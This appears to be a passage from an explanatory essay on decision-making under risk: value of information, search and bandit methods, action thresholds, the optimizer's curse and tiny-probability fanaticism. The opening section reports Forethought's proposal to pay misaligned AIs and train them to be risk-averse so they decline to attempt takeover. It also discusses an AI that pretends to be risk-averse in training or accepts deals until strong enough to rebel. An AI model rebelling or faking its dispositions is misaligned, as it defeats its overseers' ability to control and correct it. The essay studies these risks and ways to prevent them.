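Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, applies this concern to AI systems that try to seize power. A misaligned AI has goals its developers did not intend, and if it pursues them openly, people will probably modify it or shut it down. Rebelling may be its only hope of achieving those goals, and it loses little if the rebellion fails. Forethought proposes paying AIs for their work and letting them spend the money as they like, subject to safety checks. An AI that rebelled and failed would then lose its future pay.

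A risk-neutral AI, which cares only about the average amount of resources it gets, would need an enormous offer to cooperate rather than rebel. Suppose it thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning control of the whole universe. It would cooperate only for more than half the universe, even if it were certain to receive what it was offered. If it thought it had only a 51% chance of receiving it, the offer would have to be about 98% of the universe.

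Forethought therefore suggests training AIs to be risk-averse about their own resources. Such an AI might take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. In the report's main example, wealth of w dollars has the utility:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

This utility can never exceed 1, and it is already about 0.98 at $394. A rebellion with a 50% chance of success therefore has an expected utility of about 0.5, however much the AI could win. If the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that people will pay it x dollars for cooperating, it cooperates when:

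0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

A payment of $394 is enough. Forethought calculates that this equals a continuing wage of about 10 cents a day if the AI discounts future money at 10% a year. More generally, if the AI gives payment a probability p and a successful rebellion a probability q, the offer must exceed 100 × ln(p / (p − q)) dollars. If the AI were 90% sure of being paid, about $81 would be enough. If it thought a successful rebellion was at least as likely as payment, no offer would work.

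Salamon presents an earlier version of the idea in a talk, *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, and credits most of the work to Carl Shulman. She imagines an AI that wants copies of a particular genome, up to some maximum number. If a trillionth of the universe has room for that many, the AI will prefer a guaranteed trillionth to a 10% chance of the whole. If it wants enough copies to fill the universe, it will prefer the gamble. Like the hungry bird, the AI takes the risk only if the safe option leaves it far short of its target.

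An AI can also be too risk-averse. Suppose it can either cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or try to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. The AI in Forethought's example would cooperate, but a much more risk-averse one would steal because it cares so much about getting something. A less risk-averse AI is easier to tolerate. If its risk-aversion coefficient were 0.000001 instead of 0.01, it would need an offer of about $3.94 million to cooperate, which Forethought thinks could still be affordable if the AI did very valuable work.

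### Whether trained caution would hold

The proposal depends on AIs staying risk-averse when the stakes are far higher than in training. Developers can offer a model small amounts of money, but they can't safely offer it a real chance to take over the world. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained models to make risk-averse choices at low stakes and then asked them about astronomically large ones. Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, chose the safe "Cooperate" option 2% of the time before training and around 70% of the time after the best training methods. A safeguard that fails about three times in ten would still be a weak defence against a takeover, and Zhang and colleagues also conclude that the training is not yet reliable enough.

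In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained models to behave as if they always had those descriptions in front of them. The two Gemma models learned the character well, while the two Qwen models improved much less on the standard test. When the researchers changed the format of the questions, however, the best Qwen models chose the intended option 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46–57% for models trained on the original format. The larger Gemma model was too cautious when the two options were nearly equally good. All four models also became more likely to prefer immediate rewards, which could be a problem if developers want to pay them later.

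Both studies, which Thornley co-wrote, measure what models say they would choose, mostly in hypothetical situations. They don't test whether a model that wanted to take over would turn down a real opportunity.

Developers can't count on newer models being risk-averse without special training. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) found that most recent models are closer to risk-neutral than older ones. They asked models to choose between a fixed number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at 7.57 guaranteed tokens. GPT-5.6 valued it at 9.49, which the researchers count as risk-neutral on their test. Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse, and Claude Opus 5.5 often refused to choose at all. The study used only even-odds gambles, so it is weak evidence of how a model would treat a small chance of an enormous prize.

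A commenter in *Risk Averse AIs*, an online discussion of the proposal, found it odd to expect that developers could make an AI risk-averse about paperclips but couldn't stop it from wanting to fill the universe with them. Forethought answers that risk aversion is an easier target. Developers can calculate the right choice between two gambles exactly, but they may struggle to tell whether an AI that has written millions of lines of code has followed their instructions. Many degrees of risk aversion would also work. These are good reasons to expect the training to be easier, but they don't show that the AI would stay risk-averse when it had a real opportunity to seize power. An AI that already wanted power could also pretend to be risk-averse during training.

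Outsiders could bribe an AI that works for small payments. Forethought replies that a risk-averse AI would care more about whether it gets paid than about how much. If it thought the developer had a 51% chance of paying the promised $394 and an outsider had at most a 50% chance of keeping its promise, it would stay loyal even if the outsider promised the whole universe. But this protects the developer only while the AI trusts the developer more, because an outsider it trusted more could win it over with a small offer.

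Some critics think payments would only postpone a rebellion. In another online discussion, also titled *Risk Averse AIs*, a commenter argued that risk-averse AIs might accept deals until they were strong enough to win. On this view, an early takeover attempt that was very likely to fail could be better, because a failed attempt would convince people of the danger more than a deal would. Thornley replied that an AI would make such an attempt only if it had a real chance of success, perhaps more than 1%, and that people might still dismiss a failed attempt as an isolated mistake.

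The commenter agreed that this could happen but still expected a failed takeover to be more persuasive than a deal. The commenter also worried that very cautious AIs might refuse deals. Thornley then suggested a safer way to get evidence. People could give an AI some money, promise not to punish it however it spent the money, and instruct it to donate to a particular charity. If it spent the money on something else, anyone with access to the AI could repeat the experiment. Thornley accepts that payments won't restrain an AI that is almost certain to succeed. He thinks they would still be worthwhile if earlier, weaker AIs used the time for useful safety research.

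## What a probably failing attempt is worth for what it teaches

Giving an AI some money and watching how it spends it can teach people something they might otherwise learn from a failed takeover, with far less harm. The rover's engineer should also look for a way to learn a lot while losing little. Climbing the slope for a second rover's benefit would lose 13 more points on average than taking the slow route. To judge whether the lesson is worth that loss, she has to work out what the second rover's operators would do differently after learning it.

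### Testing the slope before climbing it

The value of information is how much better a planner expects to do if it can learn something before choosing. Suppose the rover has a probe that always identifies the ground correctly. It climbs if the ground is firm, which yields 90 points, and otherwise takes the slow route, which yields 3 on average:

0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 3 = 29.1

Without the probe, the rover's best option is worth 3 points. The engineer should therefore run the test if it uses fewer than 26.1 points. The test also keeps the rover off the ice altogether.

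A simpler probe might detect only one kind of ground.

| What the probe detects | Average result with the probe | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Firm, soft or icy ground | 29.1 | 26.1 |
| Ice only | 22.6 | 19.6 |
| Soft ground only | 3 | 0 |

The ice probe provides most of the benefit, because the rover can climb whenever there is no ice and risk only a harmless failure. The soft-ground probe is worth nothing on its own. If the ground isn't soft, it could still be icy, and climbing averages −10, so the rover takes the slow route whatever the reading. But adding the soft-ground probe to the ice probe would gain another 6.5 points.

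Probes also make mistakes. A probe that reports "firm" on 90% of firm ground and on 20% of soft or icy ground is still worth about 15.7 points. If it instead reports "firm" on 60% of soft or icy ground, its value drops to 0.03 points, because its reports are too unreliable to help the rover much.

"Information Value Theory", a 1966 article by Ronald Howard reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984), gives the example of a company bidding for a contract. The company's own cost could be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid anything from 0 to 2. If the unit is a million dollars, the company should bid $1.25 million, for an average profit of about $281,000. Learning its own cost before bidding would add only about $10,000 to that average, while learning the rival's bid would add $281,000. The company can use the rival's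 bid to decide whether to win the contract and at what price, but it can do much less with its own cost. Learning both would add $302,000, slightly more than the two separate gains combined.

Howard's calculation assumes a clairvoyant who is never wrong, so it gives an upper limit on what any real investigation is worth. The company shouldn't pay an accountant more than $10,000 to study its costs, however good the accountant is. A planner can set a similar limit on the time it spends thinking, since further computation is another way to get information.

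A planner can price information by subtracting the average payoff without it from the average payoff with it, but only if the planner cares about average payoff alone. According to *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*, planners with other attitudes to risk can have reason to pay more for one investigation even though another would add more to their expected utility.

Suppose the second rover will face the same slope, has its own goal worth 100 points, and is run by people who can see what happened to the first. The first rover's climb is then a perfect test for the second. That test is worth 26.1 points to the second rover, well above the 13 points the first gives up by climbing. If the second rover might never arrive, the climb is still justified as long as the chance of its arrival is above about one half.

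### Which option to try first

Often the only way to test an option is to spend resources trying it. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved a general version of this problem. A searcher faces several closed boxes. She knows how likely each prize is in each box, and each box has an opening fee. She can open as many as she likes, one at a time, and then keeps the best prize she has found or her fallback, whichever is worth more.

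Weitzman proved that she needs only one number for each box, its reservation value z. If her fallback is worth exactly z, opening the box and leaving it shut are equally good. The fee c then equals the average gain over z:

c = average of max(prize − z, 0)

Suppose a box costs 5 to open and contains 100 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. Then 0.1 × (100 − z) = 5, so z is 50. A searcher with a fallback of 20 should open this box, even though its average prize is 10 and she will find nothing nine times in ten. She keeps her fallback if the box is empty, so opening it is worth 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 20 − 5 = 23.

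If the same box costs 12 to open, the fee is more than the average prize. Opening it can make sense only if the fallback is negative, in which case even an empty box is an improvement:

0.1 × (100 − z) + 0.9 × (0 − z) = 12, so z = −2

The searcher should open this box only if her fallback is worse than −2. For example, if she faced a penalty of 5 for opening nothing, she would do better to open the box and lose 2 on average.

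With several boxes, she opens the one with the highest reservation value first. She stops when her best prize or her fallback is worth more than the reservation value of every box still closed. Suppose she has ten of the boxes that cost 5, and a fallback of zero. She keeps opening them until she finds a prize or runs out of boxes. Any one box will probably be empty, but her chance of finding a prize is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 0.65. Her average result after fees is 32.6, compared with 5 if she had only one box.

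The rule sometimes puts an option with a lower average payoff first. In Weitzman's main example, a firm can develop two technologies but will use only one of them. Alpha costs 15 to develop and saves either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega costs 20 and saves 240 with probability 0.2, and otherwise saves nothing. On its own, alpha is worth 62.5 on average and omega only 28. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023) leaves out the interest and delays in Weitzman's version and gives reservation values of 70 for alpha and 140 for omega. Because omega's reservation value is higher, the firm should start with omega, which gives it 78 on average, compared with 75 if it starts with alpha.

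The 3-point advantage comes from sometimes not having to pay for alpha. A firm that starts with alpha will go on to try omega whatever it finds, so it always pays for both. A firm that starts with omega has a one-in-five chance of success, in which case it doesn't need to spend 15 on alpha. With Weitzman's interest and delays included, the advantage shrinks to 0.4 (56.3 against 55.9). If the firm could develop only one technology, it should choose alpha.

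Only prizes above z affect a box's place in the order, because the searcher can ignore a poor prize and keep searching. Weitzman concludes that she should try risky options early "in hopes of striking it rich early and ending the search". When every option leads to the same reward, she should start with the one that has the highest chance of success per unit of time or money spent. Suppose a mechanic knows one repair that takes a minute and works 10% of the time, and another that takes ten minutes and works 60% of the time. He should try the one-minute repair first, because that order takes 10 minutes on average and the reverse takes 10.4.

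Weitzman's searcher also must open a box before taking its prize. Doval points out that the rule's simplicity depends on this assumption. But the rover can climb without testing the ground. Beyhaghi and Cai report that finding the best policy becomes computationally hard once the searcher can take boxes unopened. However, she can always get at least 80% of the best possible value with a policy that fixes in advance which boxes she will inspect before taking.

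The boxes must also be independent. If opening one box reveals something about the others, Weitzman expects it will often be worth opening earlier, but he found no simple rule for how much earlier.

### Choosing again and again

Weitzman's searcher collects one prize and stops. A planner that faces the same choice many times can make up for a loss in one round by using what it learned in all the later ones. Researchers measure its performance by its regret, which is how much less it earns than if it had always taken the action that is actually best.

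*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent with three actions, each of which either succeeds or fails. The agent has tried two of them a thousand times each and the third only five times. The last two columns show how two common methods would treat the actions.

| Action | Tries | Successes | Success rate so far | Score with optimism bonus | Chance of selection by Thompson sampling |
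|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 600 | 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 400 | 0.4 | 0.52 | About 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 0.4 | 2.14 | 0.18 |

An agent that always picks the action with the highest success rate so far will probably take action 1 forever. Actions 2 and 3 have the same success rate so far, but the agent knows that action 2 is worse than action 1, while action 3 might be better. If the agent began by treating every success rate as equally likely, it now estimates action 3's rate at 0.43 and gives it an 18% chance of being above 0.6.

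Whether the agent should try action 3 depends on how many rounds are left. Each try loses about 0.17 successes on average. Knowing action 3's exact rate would gain the agent an average of about 0.017 successes in each later round, including the likely case that the knowledge doesn't change its choice. Over ten later rounds, even exact knowledge would gain slightly less than one try loses, so the agent should stay with action 1. Over a thousand, it would gain about 17 successes, enough to make up for nearly a hundred tries.

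This sum is hard to calculate exactly when there are many actions, so algorithms use shortcuts. One is optimism in the face of uncertainty, which Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012) explain in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*. The agent considers every description of its environment that fits the data reasonably well, and acts as if the most favourable one were true. It does well if the optimism is justified, and otherwise uses the disappointing results to correct its view of the environment.

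Upper-confidence-bound algorithms put this into practice by adding a bonus to each action's average. A common choice is:

score = average so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the total number of tries and n is the number of tries of that action. The bonus is 0.12 for each of the first two actions and 1.74 for the third, so the agent tries action 3 next. The bonus for an action shrinks as the agent tries it more. This formula is generous, since it gives action 3 a score of 2.14 and no success rate can exceed 1. If action 3's true success rate is only 40%, the agent will try it about 140 more times before returning to action 1, giving up roughly 28 successes.

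Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, is more selective. In each round, the agent randomly draws a success rate for each action from its current beliefs and takes the action with the highest draw. It therefore chooses each action with the probability it assigns to that action being the best. Here, it tries action 3 about 18% of the time and almost never tries action 2. An agent that explored by picking at random between actions 2 and 3 would waste half its experiments on action 2, which it already knows is worse.

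*Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2012) shows that with N actions and T rounds, Thompson sampling's expected regret grows no faster than √(NT ln T), up to a constant. If the number of rounds increases from a thousand to a million, this limit increases only about 45 times. The average regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero, and although the agent will make many bad choices, they become a smaller share of the total.

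### When the lesson is not worth the attempt

All of these methods need later decisions in which the planner can use what it learns. Russo and colleagues contrast website advertisements with a banner beside a highway. The website can show a doubtful advertisement to a few visitors and drop it within minutes. The highway banner may stay up for months in front of every driver, so an experiment costs far more and the advertiser has few chances to use the result.

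A failure may also teach very little. Suppose a researcher gives a new method a 10% chance of being sound, and even a sound method would fail 95% of the time. After one failure, she should lower her estimate only to about 9.5%, and it would take 47 failures in a row to bring it below 1%. If a sound method would always work, a single failure would show that this one is unsound. If she can make only one attempt at the method that usually fails, she should judge it by its chance of success, because a failure will hardly change what she does next. A failure also teaches less when its cause is unclear. If the rover goes silent halfway up the slope, its operators may not know whether it hit ice or its battery died.

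A planner may be able to learn the same lesson with a smaller loss. If the first rover climbs, it averages −10 points and the second, which benefits from the climb, averages 29.1. Their total is 19.1, compared with 6 if both take the slow route. But if the first rover can use a perfect probe that takes 4 points off its score, it averages 25.1, and the total rises to 54.2. The engineer should therefore look for a reversible test that loses few points before she considers the gamble, even if the gamble would be better than nothing.

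The case for trying things is weakest when a failed attempt takes away later choices. Weitzman considers this in a footnote, where opening a box may cause an accident that ends the search and destroys every reward, including the fallback. For the box that costs 5 and holds 100 with probability 0.1, a 5% chance of an accident lowers the reservation value from 50 to about 31. A 20% chance, the same as the rover's chance of hitting ice, lowers it to about 11.

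An optimism bonus is largest for actions the agent has never tried, even if they would destroy the agent. Some algorithms, however, explore within a safety limit and have guarantees about how often they exceed it.

Weitzman also considers a miner whose only machine may break down permanently after each mine it digs. Suppose one mine holds 100 ounces of gold and has a 50% chance of breaking the machine, while another holds 30 ounces and has a 10% chance. The miner gets 115 ounces on average if he digs the richer mine first, and 120 if he digs it second.

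## How the fallback, the gain and the loss set the probability at which to act

The miner does better to leave the richer mine until last, because he loses nothing if the machine breaks when no mines remain. The risk he should accept depends on what he would lose and what else he could do. For a single attempt, a planner can use the same considerations to set the minimum probability of success at which it will act.

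### Deriving the threshold

Suppose an attempt gains G points if it succeeds and loses H points if it fails, while the fallback is worth F. G and H already allow for anything the planner pays whatever happens. If the probability of success is p, the attempt has an expected value of pG − (1 − p)H. The planner should act when this is greater than F:

pG − (1 − p)H > F

p(G + H) > F + H

p > (F + H) / (G + H)

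The table shows the threshold for an attempt that gains 100 or loses 50.

| Value of the fallback | Calculation | Act if the chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 90 / 150 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 50 / 150 | 0.33 |
| −35 | 15 / 150 | 0.1 |

With a 20% chance of success, the attempt has an expected value of −20. That is worse than stopping with no loss but better than a fallback that loses 35.

A planner that runs out of options may go through all three rows. It starts with a safe alternative worth 40, loses it, and later finds that even stopping carries a penalty. The threshold falls each time because F falls, although the attempt is no better. Adding a safe way to stop raises the threshold. With a fallback worth 40, the planner in the last row should no longer make an attempt that has a 50% chance of success. A human who can take over a blocked task is a fallback of this kind, so the same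 formula gives the chance of success below which an agent should escalate.

Points the planner has already lost don't change the threshold. If it has lost 20, success leaves it with 80, failure with −70, and stopping without further loss with −20. The threshold is (−20 + 70) / (80 + 70), which is still 0.33. A planner that takes more risks because it has already lost a lot is making a mistake, unless the loss has also made its fallback worse.

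The formula also gives each action its own threshold, which is why no single certainty threshold suited both of the rover's routes. The slow route gains 95 or loses 5, so its threshold is 0.05, and its 0.08 chance of success is enough. The slope gains 90 if it succeeds and loses an average of about 53 if it fails, counting soft and icy failures together. Its threshold is 0.37, so its 0.3 chance of success is too low.

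### The treatment threshold in medicine

Doctors face the same problem when they have to treat a patient before they are sure of the diagnosis. In 1975, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a formula for the probability of disease above which a doctor should treat. As Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi, in *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, explain, it assumes that the patient either has one particular illness or doesn't, and that an effective treatment exists. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write it as:

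threshold = 1 / (1 + benefit / harm)

The benefit is how much better off an ill patient is with treatment than without it, and the harm is how much worse off a healthy patient is with it. For a planner with a fixed fallback, the benefit is G − F and the harm is F + H, which gives the same threshold as before. In the first row of the table, the benefit is 60 and the harm is 90, so the threshold is 1 / (1 + 60/90) = 0.6.

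*Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* gives an example in which the loss is 95 for an undetected illness, 15 for a treated one, 5 for an unnecessary intervention and 0 for leaving a healthy person alone. The benefit of treating an ill person is 80 and the harm of treating a healthy one is 5, so the doctor should intervene whenever the risk of illness is above 5.9%. This policy is right even though about 94 in 100 interventions are unnecessary among patients just over the threshold.

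In this example, the values of acting and of the fallback both depend on whether the patient is ill. The fallback is doing nothing, which leads to a loss of 95 if the patient is ill and 0 if not. A doctor who assumed that doing nothing always had a loss of 0 would never treat anyone, because treatment always has a loss of at least 5. Other planners can make the same mistake when stopping is worst in exactly the situations where acting would work.

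The threshold assumes that the doctor can't learn more before deciding. When a test is available, *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) uses two thresholds instead. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower one, treats without testing above the upper one, and tests and follows the result in between. For the attempt that gains 100 or loses 50, with a fallback that gains and loses nothing, suppose running a test subtracts 2 points and correctly predicts success or failure 90% of the time. The planner should take the fallback if the chance of success is below 0.07, act at once if it is above 0.78, and otherwise run the test.

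Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting the same harm twice. A doctor deciding whether to continue blood thinners for someone who has had a clot might use the chance of another clot as the probability of disease, and then use it again to measure how bad the disease is. They instead treat the patient's tendency to form clots as certain and calculate how high the risk of another clot must be:

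lowest risk worth treating = risk of harm from treatment / share of clots the treatment prevents

If a drug prevented 80% of clots but caused serious bleeding in 2% of patients, a patient who thought a serious bleed was as bad as a clot should take it when the risk of another clot was above 2.5%. For a patient who thought a bleed was twice as bad, the threshold would be 5%. The rover's engineer would count the ice twice if she lowered the slope's chance of success because of it and also subtracted points for it from the value of reaching the goal.

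### When the numbers are wrong

Doctors rarely know the benefits and harms exactly. According to Gouvernet and his co-authors, Pauker and Kassirer's method is still usable, because a doctor can vary the numbers and see whether the decision changes. Suppose a planner thinks an attempt has a 0.4 chance of gaining 100 and otherwise loses 50, while stopping, its fallback, is worth 0. Acting looks 10 points better than stopping. The table shows how far each estimate could move, with the others unchanged, before stopping became the better choice.

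| Estimate | Planner's figure | Stopping is better if the true figure is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 0.4 | below 0.33 |
| Gain | 100 | below 75 |
| Loss | 50 | above 67 |
| Fallback | 0 | above 10 |

The planner doesn't need to know the exact chance of success, only whether it is above 0.33. If the chance is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6, the planner can use the average, 0.4. But the planner can't average the chance and the gain separately if errors in the two estimates are related. Suppose one adviser expects a 0.6 chance of gaining 50, and another expects a 0.2 chance of gaining 150. The averages are again 0.4 and 100, but the attempt is worth 10 if the first adviser is right and −10 if the second is. If both are equally credible, the attempt is no better than stopping.

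Small errors in the estimated chance of success matter much more for long shots. An attempt with a 1% chance of gaining 10,000 and a 99% chance of losing 50 has a threshold of about 0.5%. If the true chance is half a percentage point lower than the planner thinks, almost all of the apparent advantage disappears. The same error in the earlier example would change the value of acting by less than one point. Few people could tell a 1% chance of success from a 0.5% chance by judgment alone.

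A planner that declines to estimate the probability still has to choose. In *On expected utility, part 2*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a gardener who wants to go for a walk but has heard that deer may eat the garden. The garden is worth ten walks. To act consistently with expected utility, the gardener should go only if the chance of deer is below 10%. Someone who goes while insisting that nobody can estimate the chance is acting as if it were below 10%. It is better to work out the threshold first and then judge from the evidence whether the chance is above or below it.

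### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Some errors don't cancel out even if every estimate is right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that a planner that picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed. In their simplest example, quoted in an online article also called *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the planner expects 0.85 and gets 0. With a hundred such options, the highest estimate would average about 2.5. The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values are further apart, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed when they corrected an error in their original simulation.

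A planner can have this problem even with only one option. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studies language-model systems that propose changes to themselves and keep the ones that test well. In one of its calculations, a change makes the system worse, and the random error in the test has a standard deviation equal to the size of that harm. The test is right on average, but if the system keeps the change only when the test shows an improvement, the kept changes look better than they are by about 1.53 times the harm.

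Suppose a stuck planner has an action that is really 10 points worse than its fallback of stopping, and the standard deviation of its estimates is also 10. About 16% of the time, the action will look better than stopping, by an average of about 5 points. If the planner independently estimates ten such actions, there is an 82% chance that at least one will look better than stopping. A planner that keeps generating ideas until one looks better than stopping will therefore usually find one, even if all of them are bad.

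An overestimate does harm only if it changes the choice. *Valuing Winners* (2026) points out that a decision-maker's regret depends on which option it selects, not on that option's estimate. If a planner must choose among several equally uncertain actions, the one with the highest estimate may still be the best choice. Overestimates are most dangerous when the planner compares a long list of uncertain actions with a fallback whose value it knows well.

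The usual correction is to move each estimate towards the average for actions of that kind. Suppose the values of the actions open to a stuck planner are normally distributed with a mean of −20 and a standard deviation of 10, and the errors in its estimates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20. The planner should keep only a fifth of each estimate's difference from the average, because 10² / (10² + 20²) = 0.2. An action estimated at +15 therefore has an expected value of −20 + 0.2 × 35 = −13, and the planner should stop if stopping has a value of 0. This correction works only if the planner has a realistic idea of how good such actions usually are.

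Retesting the chosen action with fresh data removes error from lucky measurements, but it doesn't help if the planner's model is wrong in the same way each time. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a simple model predicts past results accurately and the analyst keeps separate data for checking. The model is wrong only where data are scarce, which is where the option with the highest predicted value lies. That prediction can be arbitrarily high while the true result is zero. The example is artificial, but a planner that has tried everything familiar probably has little evidence about the actions it is still considering.

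*Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) suggests choosing policies by both their predicted value and how strong the evidence is likely to be that they beat the current policy. A planner that does this gives up some predicted value for a better chance that the improvement is real.

### When the gain has no limit

If the loss is 50 and the fallback is worth 0, the threshold falls as the possible gain rises:

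| Gain | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.048 |
| 1 million | 0.00005 |
| 1 trillion | 0.00000000005 |

A very low threshold can be sensible. Carlsmith imagines a thousand people drowning. A rescuer can either save one of them, chosen at random, or take a 1% chance of saving them all. The second option fails 99 times in 100, but it gives each person a 1% chance of living instead of 0.1%, so all of them would want the rescuer to take it. The rescuer's threshold is 0.1%, and a 1% chance is well above it.

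It is less sensible when somebody can lower the threshold by making a bigger promise. A stranger who offers you a trillion dollars tomorrow for the $50 in your wallet only has to convince you that the chance he will pay is slightly more than one in 20 billion. If you don't believe that, he can promise more. Threats work the same way. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) describes a view on which, for any bad outcome, a tiny chance of some extreme disaster is worse. Somebody could talk a person who holds that view out of any action by warning of a terrible enough disaster.

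Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that this problem is hard to avoid. In their example, you are on your deathbed and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives you 10 years with probability 0.999 and otherwise nothing. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and each further trade again multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999.

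| Trades | Years of life | Probability that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 693 | 10^693 | 0.5 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | 1.9 × 10^−22 |

Each trade looks excellent. If you value every year equally, a tenfold increase is worth a chance of success as low as 0.1, and the devil offers 0.999. But after 50,000 trades, you will almost certainly die that night. (Some online copies of the story have 30,000 trades and still put the chance below one in 10^21. It would really be about 9 × 10^−14.)

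Beckstead and Thomas prove that any way of ranking such gambles must have at least one of three features:

- Recklessness: for any guaranteed payoff, however good, and any probability, however small, there is some larger payoff that would be better to have at that probability.
- Timidity: sometimes a tiny fall in the probability of a payoff matters more than any finite increase in its size.
- Intransitivity: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

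The proof follows the devil's trades. If you are never timid, a large enough payoff always makes the next small fall in probability worthwhile, so a series of improvements can take you to any probability, however low. If a series of improvements always leaves you better off than at the start, the last ticket is better than the first, which is recklessness. Rejecting that assumption means accepting intransitivity. Someone who did so could pay a penny for each of the 50,000 trades, then pay again to get the original ticket back, and end up with the same ticket and less money. Beckstead and Thomas set intransitivity aside and compare timidity with recklessness.

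### Limiting how good an outcome can be

A planner can avoid recklessness by putting an upper limit on utility, as the risk-averse AI in Forethought's example did with the function 1 − e^(−0.01w). If w stands for years of life instead of dollars, a planner with this function would accept the devil's first three trades and then stop, with a 99.7% chance of living 1,000 years. Living 1,000 years already has a utility of 0.99995 out of a maximum of 1, so no number of extra years could make up for another 0.1% risk of death.

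Being more cautious about probabilities doesn't stop a planner from gambling on tiny chances of huge prizes. A planner that squares every chance of winning treats one in a thousand as one in a million. It needs a prize a thousand times larger before it gambles, but it will still gamble if prizes can grow without limit. Beckstead and Thomas show that risk-weighted expected utility, a leading theory of risk aversion, has the same problem unless utility has an upper limit.

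The limit has odd effects of its own. Beckstead and Thomas compare two gambles on a fair coin:

| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10^10 happy years | 1 hour of misery |
| B | 10^80 happy years | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

If 10^10 years is close enough to the upper limit, the extra years in B are worth less than one second of misery, and A is better, though most people would choose B. This choice involves no tiny probabilities, so the limit affects decisions unrelated to the problem it was meant to solve.

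It can also make a choice depend on events far away. Francis's *Summary*, a short account of the paper, gives an example with a rescuer in a distant galaxy. Suppose the utility of saving n lives is 1 − e^(−n/1000), and you can choose between a large plan with a 50% chance of saving 10,000 people and a small plan with a 1% chance of saving 5,000. The large plan is obviously better. Now suppose the distant rescuer will save 5,000 other people in exactly the cases where your large plan would work, and your small plan would work only in cases where the rescuer saves nobody. The rescuer's 5,000 lives already bring the total utility to 0.993, so the large plan adds only 0.0034 on average, while the small plan adds 0.0099. Under this utility function, you should now choose the small plan, although you can't affect the distant rescue and your plans would save the same people as before.

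A defender of limits can reply that it is reasonable to care more about doing good where little good exists. Someone who sets the limit high enough can also choose gamble B in the coin example and refuse only when the numbers are far larger. Beckstead and Thomas's argument would still apply to those numbers, but people's intuitions about numbers that large may be less reliable. Beckstead and Thomas acknowledge that large payoffs are hard to comprehend, though they use this to defend recklessness.

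They also find serious problems with having no limit. In the St Petersburg gamble, a player has a 1/2 chance of winning 2 units of utility, a 1/4 chance of winning 4, a 1/8 chance of winning 8, and so on. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. The gamble therefore seems better than any prize it could pay, and the player would want to give up whatever she won to play again. A reckless planner would also prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however tiny, to any certain finite reward. The theories with upper limits that Beckstead and Thomas consider don't have these problems.

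For most planners, the task itself limits how much a result can be worth. The rover's goal is worth 100 points, and no result of the mission is worth more. With a loss of 50 and a fallback worth 0, the rover's threshold can never fall below 0.33, however good a proposal sounds. A planner whose task has a natural best result should use that result's value as the maximum gain in the formula, and doesn't need to worry about the devil's trades, which are a problem only for goals with no such limit.

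### Ignoring small probabilities

Another proposal is to treat any probability below some cutoff as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714, and Beckstead and Thomas mention the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton as recent defenders. With a cutoff of one in a million, you can ignore the stranger who promises a trillion dollars. But you would make 13,808 trades with the devil before stopping, and by then your ticket would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of working. To stop while the ticket was still more likely than not to work, you would have to ignore any probability below one half, and then the rescuer could never try to save the thousand people.

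The result of a simple cutoff also depends on how the planner divides up the outcomes. Suppose the planner ignores any outcome with a probability below 0.01, and an attempt has a 0.3 chance of success. If it counts success as one outcome, it makes the attempt. If it divides success at the same attempt into a hundred equally likely outcomes, each has a probability of 0.003, and it ignores all of them.

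Beckstead and Thomas fix this by ranking the outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the two ends, except to break ties. An outcome is too extreme to count if the chance of getting something at least as good, or at least as bad, is below the cutoff. The 0.3 chance of success now counts however finely the planner divides it.

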